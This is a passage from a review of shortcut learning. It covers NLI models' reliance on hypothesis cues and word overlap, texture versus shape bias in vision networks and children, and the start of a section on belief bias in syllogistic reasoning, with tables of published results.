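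Editing the premise while keeping the hypothesis is a cleaner test of whether a model uses the premise. If the premise about the dogs becomes "Two dogs are sitting on a sofa", then "The pets are sitting on a couch" changes from a contradiction to an entailment, and a model that uses only the hypothesis will miss the change. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) wrote 600 such examples, half of them from SNLI, for *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They started from pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, so most were likely to contain a cue.

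RoBERTa, trained on SNLI in the ordinary way, gave the new label for 90% of the pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment, 76–78% in four of the other five kinds of change, and only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. Its accuracy averaged 73% across all six kinds, compared with 91% on ordinary SNLI pairs. A word-based classifier that read both sentences scored 16%.

The paper's title is too strong for these results. RoBERTa usually followed the premise, but its weak result on neutral pairs is what one would expect if it also gave weight to the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger themselves conclude that a good partial-input score is a warning sign, not proof of how a model behaves with the full input. They compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating, who has to cheat when part of the information is hidden but may still learn the task properly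 when given all of it.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that reliance on the partial input varies with both. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested RoBERTa on premises that gave no useful information about the hypothesis. Its accuracy was 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it fell below chance. A model that ignored cues in the hypothesis would have scored near chance on both. RoBERTa evidently still relied on these cues when the premise didn't help, much as people who barely glimpse an object in a kitchen guess "bread".

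### Word overlap

A hypothesis-only test cannot detect cues in the relation between premise and hypothesis. Workers create such a cue when they write entailments by deleting words from the premise. For example, a worker could shorten the premise about the dogs to "Two dogs are running", which still follows from the original. From such pairs, a model could learn to predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis.

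McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for three versions of this rule with HANS, a set of 30,000 generated sentence pairs. The rule gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. They asked only whether the hypothesis follows, so guessing scores 50%. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, which kept models and people from judging a hypothesis by how believable it sounds. The table shows the three heuristics, how many MultiNLI training pairs support or contradict each, and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI.

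| Heuristic | It accepts | A pair on which it fails | Training pairs for / against | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of the premise's words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
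| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. Three older kinds of network did worse than BERT on most of the pairs where the heuristics fail.

The makeup of the MNLI training set helps explain why models trained on it tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share words. Only 2,419 of its 392,702 pairs, about 0.6%, have a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words, and in about nine out of ten of those the premise entails the hypothesis. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that is missing from the hypothesis, so a network could classify them correctly by learning one more shortcut. The training set therefore has few pairs that a network could get right only by learning the intended rule.

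In other tests, BERT could tell the subject of a sentence from its object, so it probably had the information it needed for HANS pairs that swap the two, like the doctors and the lawyer. Its accuracy on those pairs was 0%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the training data did too little to make it use that information for inference. A network's design also matters. Of the three older networks, all trained on the same data, the one that received each sentence as a grammatical tree did best on the subsequence and constituent pairs.

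Chance also affects which rules a model learns. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. On MultiNLI, the models fell into two groups. One mostly ignored word order, and the other used heuristics that require some grammar. On a related task, recognising questions that mean the same, models at the centre of each group stayed in that group after longer training. An account in which a network always adopts the easiest rule has to allow for this, because models with the same architecture, data and training method learned different rules.

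### People on the same sentences

McCoy and colleagues also gave a sample of HANS to 95 crowd workers, who were right 76% of the time, and to three linguists unfamiliar with the project, who were right 97% of the time. Crowd workers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But BERT's errors were almost all in cases where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise. The crowd workers were right 75% of the time when it followed and 77% when it did not, so their mistakes did not come from accepting any hypothesis that repeated the premise's words.

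Some sentences can still lead people into the same error. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. The words "Jerry played the violin" appear consecutively in the sentence, but the grammar does not allow that reading.

The 95 workers were also a selected group. The researchers recruited 200 people and included ten very easy pairs among the questions, such as a sentence paired with itself. They discarded the answers of the 105 people who got any of these wrong. Those people had averaged 4.2 seconds per example, compared with 8.9 seconds for the others. The 76% therefore comes from the more careful half. Many of the rest seem to have saved effort by hardly reading, and nobody knows whether their guesses favoured overlapping sentences.

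### Current language models and memorised items

The models in these audits were trained specifically on inference pairs. Developers now usually give a large language model an instruction and no task-specific training. Such a model may also answer correctly because it has memorized the item, since SNLI and MultiNLI have been public for years and their sentences may be in its training data.

Memorization of test items seems to be narrow. *Hubble* (2025) planted test items in the training text of language models. For a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, it planted only one sentence from each pair, and the models did not carry what they had learned over to the other. Changing an item is therefore one way to tell memorization from ability, although it may leave shortcuts intact.

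Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used damaged sentences to compare the two explanations. Removing the nouns from the running pair leaves "Two are running through a" and "The are sitting on a". They did this to MultiNLI and to ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool strong models, which left less room for simple cues. They then measured how much of a model's performance above chance survived:

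$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{damaged}}-c}{s_{\text{intact}}-c}$$

Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third for three labels. A model that scores 90% on intact pairs and 60% on damaged ones has an *R* of 47. Damaged input makes models favour one answer, so the calculation needed a correction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs with the nouns removed. For the language models whose scores for each answer are available, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the answer with the highest result.

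The tests covered eight language models, from OLMo 3 7B, whose training text is public, to commercial systems such as GPT-4o. The table also includes RoBERTa for comparison.

| System | MultiNLI, intact | *R* without nouns | ANLI, intact | *R* without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
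| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every system except Grok 4.7 kept much more of its performance on MultiNLI than on ANLI. Memorisation does not explain the difference well. In a public collection of OLMo training text, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the premises of 72% of the pairs in the first round of ANLI, but of only 21% of the MultiNLI pairs. Models were also no more robust on pairs whose premise was in that text. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to show one by chance.

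The researchers' best evidence comes from 368 new pairs whose premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the others. When they instead removed function words, such as the negations that serve as cues, the advantage reversed.

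This is good evidence that familiar cues help current models when much of a sentence is missing, but weaker evidence about intact sentences. In the damaged running pair, "running" and "sitting" still conflict, so "contradiction" would be a sensible answer, not a shortcut. A model may also use cues only when it has little else to go on, as RoBERTa did with uninformative premises. Evidence about word overlap has the same limitation. Shuffling a sentence's words destroys its grammar but not the overlap, and the four models with public weights still kept 32–52% of their MultiNLI performance, although they may well use word order when sentences are intact.

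Grok 4.7 is the only one of the eight models that reasons before answering, and it kept about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Written reasoning may make a model less dependent on cues, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 pairs per task, without the correction for favoured answers.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models use word frequency as a guide to entailment, and that further training on inference datasets makes them rely on it more. After this training, the models did poorly on pairs in which word frequency suggested the wrong label.

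### Removing the cues

One remedy is to add training examples on which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the MultiNLI training set, about 8% of its size. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and slightly better than before on MultiNLI. To test whether it had learned a general rule, they left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT still reached 100% on pairs that swap subject and object when the added data contained none. But when they left out passive sentences whose hypothesis follows, its accuracy on those fell to 0%. The added data still contained many passives whose hypothesis does not follow, so BERT had probably learned to answer that the hypothesis does not follow whenever the premise is passive.

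Removing suspicious examples has a similar drawback. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting every contradiction with the word "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Liu and colleagues removed all SNLI training pairs with a phrase that indicated one label more than 80% of the time, which left about two thirds of the data. For ESIM, an older network, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 86.2% overall. With a threshold of 50%, 4% of the data remained, and accuracy fell to 53.8% on hard pairs and 65.3% overall.

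A third method keeps all the data and changes how much the network learns from each pair. In a product of experts, the main network trains alongside a biased one that has seen only the hypothesis, and training multiplies the probabilities the two networks give each label. When the biased network is confident in the right label, the loss is small and the main network learns little from that pair. Developers discard the biased network after training.

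*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) applied a simpler variant to a small network trained on all of SNLI. The variant gives each pair a lower weight the more confident the hypothesis-only network is. Accuracy was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% for ordinary training. The share of answers that matched the hypothesis-only network's fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 pairs with a negation and many shared words, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training, a difference of about six pairs.

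These numbers are hard to rely on. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only network whenever that network was right, so the agreement rate means little without the network's accuracy, which Mathew gives as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. The higher figure is inconsistent with the other reported results, because a model that is right on 89.1% of the test pairs and one that is right on 57.7% must agree on at least 46.8%. If the lower figure is correct, the repaired model agrees with the hypothesis-only network about as often as a perfect model would. The reported weights also do not follow from the stated formula. By the formula, a pair on which the hypothesis-only network is 38% confident should count about 3.5 times as much as one at 87%, but the reported weights differ by a factor of almost nine.

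HANS is a more demanding test of the same approach. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for candidate shortcuts automatically and then trains BERT with a product of experts. On the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 9.5% with ordinary training and averaged 54.3% with this method, which lost about one point on MultiNLI. That is a large improvement but only slightly better than guessing, and the spread across three training runs was 18.9 points in either direction.

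## Tests that set texture against shape

McCoy and colleagues could tell that BERT relied on word overlap because overlap pointed to the wrong answer in half of their sentence pairs. Vision researchers use the same method with images. A cat's outline and its fur normally indicate the same category, so a network's success on ordinary pictures doesn't show which one it uses. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, so the viewer's answer shows which cue the viewer followed.

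### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known set of these images comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, bottle and oven, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so their texture was a picture crowded with bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their test networks recognised correctly.

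Geirhos and colleagues then used style transfer to merge each chosen photograph with a texture. This algorithm adjusts an image until its layout matches the photograph and its overall surface statistics match the texture, as measured by a trained network's responses. One of the resulting images shows a cat with the wrinkled skin of an elephant. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. Their analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same category.

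Ten people looked at these images in a dark cabin. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (the main text gives 300, but the appendix's timings for a whole trial add up only with 200). A noise pattern followed, to limit further visual processing and make the comparison with networks fairer, since networks process a picture in a single pass. Viewers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. They were asked what they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer.

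Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network often used as a reference. For three older convolutional networks, it was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. Those told to ignore shape and go by texture still showed a substantial shape bias, and they took longer, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds compared with 827. When people see an image only briefly, shape seems to be easier for them to use than texture, and hard to ignore.

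The networks could do well on ImageNet without learning shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that cannot relate parts of a picture that are more than a small distance apart. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surfaces no longer indicated the category. On this version the BagNet's score was 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained on it reached 79.0%. That ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original photographs. The design can therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary photographs do not require it.

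A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, as participants were told. Fur is also more plausibly a core feature of cats than grass is of cows. The test therefore measures a preference between texture and shape, and a preference for texture counts as a shortcut only if the intended rule was to recognise objects by shape.

### Children and the names of things

Psychologists had long had evidence of a human shape preference, much of it going back to Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*. In the standard version of their task, described in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, a child learns a name for a made-up object with a simple shape, then decides which other objects share the name. One of these has exactly the same shape, and the others have very different shapes. According to *How children generalize novel nouns*,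 young children usually extend the name to the object with the same shape rather than to one with the same colour, size or texture.

This bias has more to do with naming than with vision. *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* points out that young children do not show the same preference when asked only to find a match for an object. The task also doesn't require much skill in seeing shapes, because the match is exact. Children need to know that people usually name things by shape.

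Children seem to learn the shape bias from their vocabulary. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration* reports that the bias appears by about age two, and traces it to early words, most of which, like "ball" and "spoon", each name solid objects of similar shape. A study that followed children over time found that their attention to shape grew with the number of nouns they knew. In another, 17-month-olds who received intensive training on shape-based names developed the bias early and gained words faster than a control group. *Beyond modeling abstractions*, which describes both studies, notes that the origin of such biases remains in dispute.

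Infants can learn a bias other than the shape bias. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, taught twelve 17-month-olds over seven weeks to attend to what objects do when learning their names. These infants came to extend new names to objects with the same function, as adults typically do, while twelve others who saw the same objects without names or demonstrations did not. The groups were small, but the result suggests that children's shape bias reflects the words they hear. If so, children resemble networks in favouring the feature that their training made useful.

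The adults in the cue-conflict experiment had a different task, naming a familiar kind of object after a glimpse of it. The children's and adults' preferences for shape are both called "shape bias", and one may have helped to form the other, but evidence about how two-year-olds learn words does not explain why adults recognize an outline so quickly.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Researchers summarise cue-conflict results in a single number:

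$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

*N*<sub>shape</sub> is the number of images the viewer named by shape, and *N*<sub>texture</sub> is the number named by texture. The formula is still in use, for example in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a study of networks trained on infant-like visual input.

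The calculation of shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and follows the shape on 150, the texture on 350 and neither on 500. Its shape bias is 150/500, or 0.30. A much worse network that followed the shape on 15 of those images and the texture on 35 would also score 0.30.

Real networks come close to this example. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reported that their standard ResNet-50 chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the images and the texture's for 48.4%. The remaining 39.9% of its answers matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of the images seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks.

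Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the score also depends on which answers a network may give. They tested ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the cue-conflict images. When the networks could choose from all the categories they had learned, on average 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. When they could choose only from the categories preselected for the test, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.16 with the full set of categories and 0.40 with the restricted set. Kim and colleagues think the restriction distorts the score, because a network whose unrestricted answer is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not on the list. But people also choose from 16 icons, so lifting the restriction for networks alone would make the comparison less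 equal.

### How training produces a texture bias

Hermann and colleagues asked whether texture is easier for networks to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, once labeled by shape and once by texture. One set of images consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little S's, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet also learned it from fewer examples and with less training.

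So they looked for the cause in how developers train on ImageNet. Random cropping, a standard step, cuts out part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop of a cat's flank shows fur and no outline, but its label is still "cat". Cropping therefore makes shape a less reliable clue than in the whole photograph. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the picture, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, as did that of the three other networks they tested. They then combined several changes to the training images, keeping random crops but making them larger. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with the changes accumulating from row to row.

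| Training images | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | Answers matching neither | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted in half of the images | 15.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
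| More frequent distortion | 33.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The separate counts show that the gain is real. The final network named three times as many images by their shape as the standard one, while the share of answers matching neither cue hardly changed. It also recognised 30.5% of human-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects, compared with 22.4% for the standard network. However, it was 5.5 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, where texture helps.

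Changing the network's design or its training task had smaller effects, and with ordinary image preparation every combination still followed texture most of the time. The networks' later layers contained more information about shape than the networks used in their answers. Bersch and colleagues found a similar gap with backgrounds, where image patches indicated the right object but the network's answer did not.

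Hermann and colleagues conclude that the difference between people and networks may come mostly from the data they see. But their experiments cannot show which cue a network uses more readily when both predict the label equally well. A network that learns shape easily when only shape determines the label may still ignore it when texture does too. In ImageNet, the two cues also differ in reliability, and the augmentations change that reliability.

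Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, made the cues equally reliable. In one of their artificial data sets, rectangles of one class are horizontal and either red or blue, and those of the other are vertical and either green or magenta, so colour and shape each predict the class perfectly. Another data set replaces the colours with slanted stripes. After training, four standard networks, two convolutional and two based on transformers, classified images with only the colour or stripe cue almost perfectly but performed at chance on images with only the shape cue. When the cues conflicted, the networks classified almost every image by colour or stripes.

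Some of these designs could not learn the shape task even when shape was the only cue. Small convolutional networks learned it with nearly 100% accuracy, but they too ignored shape when colour or texture was equally reliable. Jarvers and Neumann attribute this preference to the way gradient descent combines weight changes from many images. One small network, in which neighbouring locations compete, did use shape to some extent. The competition weakens the response to uniform areas and strengthens it at edges and corners. The network classified 86.5% of colourless rectangles correctly and followed shape on 68.6% of the coloured rectangles with conflicting cues, but it showed no significant preference on the striped rectangles.

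This is better evidence about availability than the photographs, because reliability cannot explain the choice. The pictures are very simple, though. A network can identify a rectangle's colour from a few pixels, but it must compare distances across the picture to tell whether the rectangle is horizontal. The difference in difficulty between recognising a cat's fur and its outline may be smaller.

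### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cue-conflict experiment itself, arguing that style transfer moves more than texture. When a chair texture covers a boat, colours and recognisable bits of chair come with it. This is partly because the textures Geirhos and colleagues chose included pictures crowded with bottles, which contain many bottle shapes.

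The texture also covers the whole picture, including the background, so the image contains much more texture than object outline. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports this objection. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture weakened, though people still followed the shape. The researchers also found it harder to separate texture from shape in that experiment.

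The human figure of 95.9% may be too high. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure, though the icons probably do not explain most of the gap between 95.9% and 22.1%. Kim and colleagues found another reason. They asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, so people may often have followed the shape because they could not make out the texture.

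Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of putting two kinds in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail and mostly keeps edges, and colour by converting the picture to grey. To weaken shape, they cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid leaves large pieces of the object intact but destroys its overall layout, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts.

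Twenty people saw 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds and in only one version. This time people chose from an alphabetical list of written names or pressed a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and some of the networks.

| Viewer | Large squares shuffled | Small squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
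|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

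ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and 28% when the small squares were shuffled. Shuffling the small squares also reduced people's accuracy most, but they kept 76%. The two ResNet50 rows show that training makes a large difference within one design, which fits the findings of Hermann and colleagues. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still lost more than three quarters of their accuracy.

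The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, because the two treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail, while the small-square shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A stronger filter would presumably have hurt the network's performance more. Comparing people with networks on the same altered pictures is safer, although the artificial borders between the squares may disturb networks more than people.

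Another problem is that, for most categories, Burgert and colleagues picked the photographs that a trained ResNet50 had classified most confidently. That network can lose more information from such pictures before its answer changes, so it may look more robust than it would on ordinary ones. On ImageNet as a whole, which has a thousand finer categories, ResNet50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and 24% when small squares were shuffled. Texture therefore mattered more there than the main experiment suggests, but shuffling still lowered accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the categories.

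The scoring rule also affects the results. In the main experiment, an answer counted only if the network gave the right category more than 50% probability. When the network's highest-ranked category counted instead, ResNet50 kept 36% on the small squares, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people. The gap between people and the best of the newer networks may therefore be partly due to scoring, but the basic ResNet50 still trails people by about 40 points.

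The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. ResNet50s trained on satellite images were more sensitive to the loss of texture, and those trained on medical images were generally more sensitive to the loss of colour. This makes sense, because a field or a residential area is recognisable mostly by its pattern and a skin lesion partly by its colour.

### A rebuilt test of texture and shape

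Kim and colleagues still aimed to measure both preferences, but built new images. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 pictures for each, cleaned them up so that each cue was easy to recognise, and checked the results by eye. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

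They also scored the networks differently, keeping all of a network's categories and scoring each picture as one divided by the rank of the correct answer. A correct category in first place scores 1, and one in hundredth place scores 1/100. A network's shape sensitivity is its average score over the shape cues, and its texture sensitivity is its average over the texture cues. A network that uses neither cue well scores low on both, a weakness that a ratio would not show.

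On this test ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original images. The ratio was misleading in other cases too. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' parameters with fewer and fewer digits, a common way to save memory, the networks became less accurate. They appeared to become more shape-biased on the old test, but on the new test they lost sensitivity to both cues. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their input looked strongly shape-biased on the old images, but were no more sensitive to shape on the new ones.

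Kim and colleagues validated the new benchmark partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised its shape scores. This check is misleading if the methods do not work. The benchmark also uses different objects for its shape and texture categories, so a preference of 0.49 reflects how well a network recognises things like clocks compared with things like strawberries, not which cue it would use for one object that has both.

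### The same pieces in a different order

Shuffling the squares of a picture damages it, so a drop in accuracy can have several causes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) instead uses pictures that remain recognizable when rearranged. An image generator made a set of 16 square pieces that shows a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, telling them apart requires using the arrangement.

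The test used 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model earned a point only if it named both pictures in a pair correctly, so answering "wolf" for both earned nothing. Random guessing would get about 1 pair in 81 right. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. The best of the 86 models came close to the human score.

ResNet50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs, and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs solved 17. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures with text, solved 56, although it did slightly worse than the other transformer on ordinary ImageNet photographs. BagNets solved between one and four pairs, so clues at the joints between neighbouring pieces are not enough to solve the puzzle.

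Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised shape bias for Geirhos and colleagues, did little or nothing to improve the anagram score. Neither did training against misleading changes to the input. Across all the models, shape bias and the anagram score were only moderately correlated (r = 0.64). Doshi and colleagues also removed the background texture from the original cue-conflict images. Without any change to the models, shape bias rose by about as much as it does after training on repainted images. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues' later objection, and it means that some of the reported gains in shape bias may come from networks learning to disregard texture without learning more about shape.

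To see what the successful models do, Doshi and colleagues restricted the flow of information within DINOv2, a transformer that learned from pictures without labels and solved 61.11% of the pairs. Its score collapsed when each patch of the picture could draw information only from patches one or two steps away, especially when the restriction was in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when they cut off only the nearby patches. The low-scoring transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

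The anagrams are computer-generated paintings of animals in a simple black texture on grey, so they cover only a small part of what people recognise. But models with high anagram scores also tended to withstand noise better (r = 0.81) and to rely more on the object and less on the background (r = 0.76), as measured with the background-swapping images of Xiao and colleagues. Shape bias was a weaker predictor of both.

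### Models trained with language

Models trained on images paired with text are closest to people on several of these tests. In Burgert and colleagues' table, CLIP matches people on the small squares, and in the anagram test SigLIP and similar models are among the best. Kim and colleagues (March 2026) tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. All three significantly preferred shape on Kim and colleagues' images, but only one did on the original cue-conflict images.

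These models differ from ResNet50 in more than language. OpenCLIP learned from about two billion pairs of pictures and text, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) comes closer to isolating language by adding language guidance to the ordinary training of image classifiers. On small cue-conflict images, standard classifiers mostly followed the texture, and the guided ones moved markedly towards shape. Given the ratio's limits, that shift alone does not show that the guided networks recognise shapes better. Language is not necessary for a shift towards shape, since DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. These results concern image classifiers, and a chat assistant built on one may answer differently.

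### Parts, outlines and surfaces

ResNet50 does not classify by texture alone, so the claim that convolutional networks go by texture while people go by shape does not hold as stated. The network loses far less accuracy when texture is removed than when an image's small squares are shuffled, even though each square still shows the object's surface. A network that used only texture would have lost little from the shuffling. But ResNet50 does not rely on the whole outline either. It keeps 83% of its accuracy when the shuffled squares are large and the object's layout is gone, and it solves only 12 of 72 anagrams.

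Together, these results suggest that ResNet50 recognises an object mainly by intact parts of moderate size and depends much less on how they fit together. In a picture 224 pixels wide, it can mostly recognise objects from pieces 75 pixels across but not from pieces 37 pixels across. People can often name an object even from the smaller pieces, and they can use the arrangement when the pieces are ambiguous.

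Ordinary convolutional networks depend on local structure more than people do, but newer networks vary in how much they share this dependence. The vision transformer trained on labels was better at using fragments than the basic ResNet50, keeping 64% of its accuracy on the small squares, more than twice the share ResNet50 kept. But a transformer trained in a similar way was not much better at using the whole image, and still failed on three quarters of the anagrams.

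## Reasoning problems given to both people and language models

Whether an argument is valid does not depend on its subject, so logic gives experimenters an intended rule that they can explain to both people and language models. They can also write arguments in which logic and common knowledge favour different answers, as shape and texture do in a cue-conflict image. These arguments have a correct answer, unlike an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, which has no correct label. A content effect occurs when believable or familiar content changes a judgment about an argument's logic. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) directly compared these effects in people and models, using two problems that psychologists had studied for decades and a simpler one.

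### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable and to reject it when it is not. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments that measured it in 120 students. Most students read passages of about 80 words and decided whether a conclusion followed logically, assuming that everything in the passage was true. Each passage contained a syllogism, an argument in which two premises relate three categories. The table shows examples from the first experiment and the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument. The last column weights each experiment by its number of students.

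| Premises | Conclusion | Valid | Believable | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | yes | yes | 92 | 86 | 91 | 89 |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | yes | no | 46 | 62 | 53 | 56 |
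| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | no | yes | 92 | 66 | 67 | 71 |
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | no | no | 8 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

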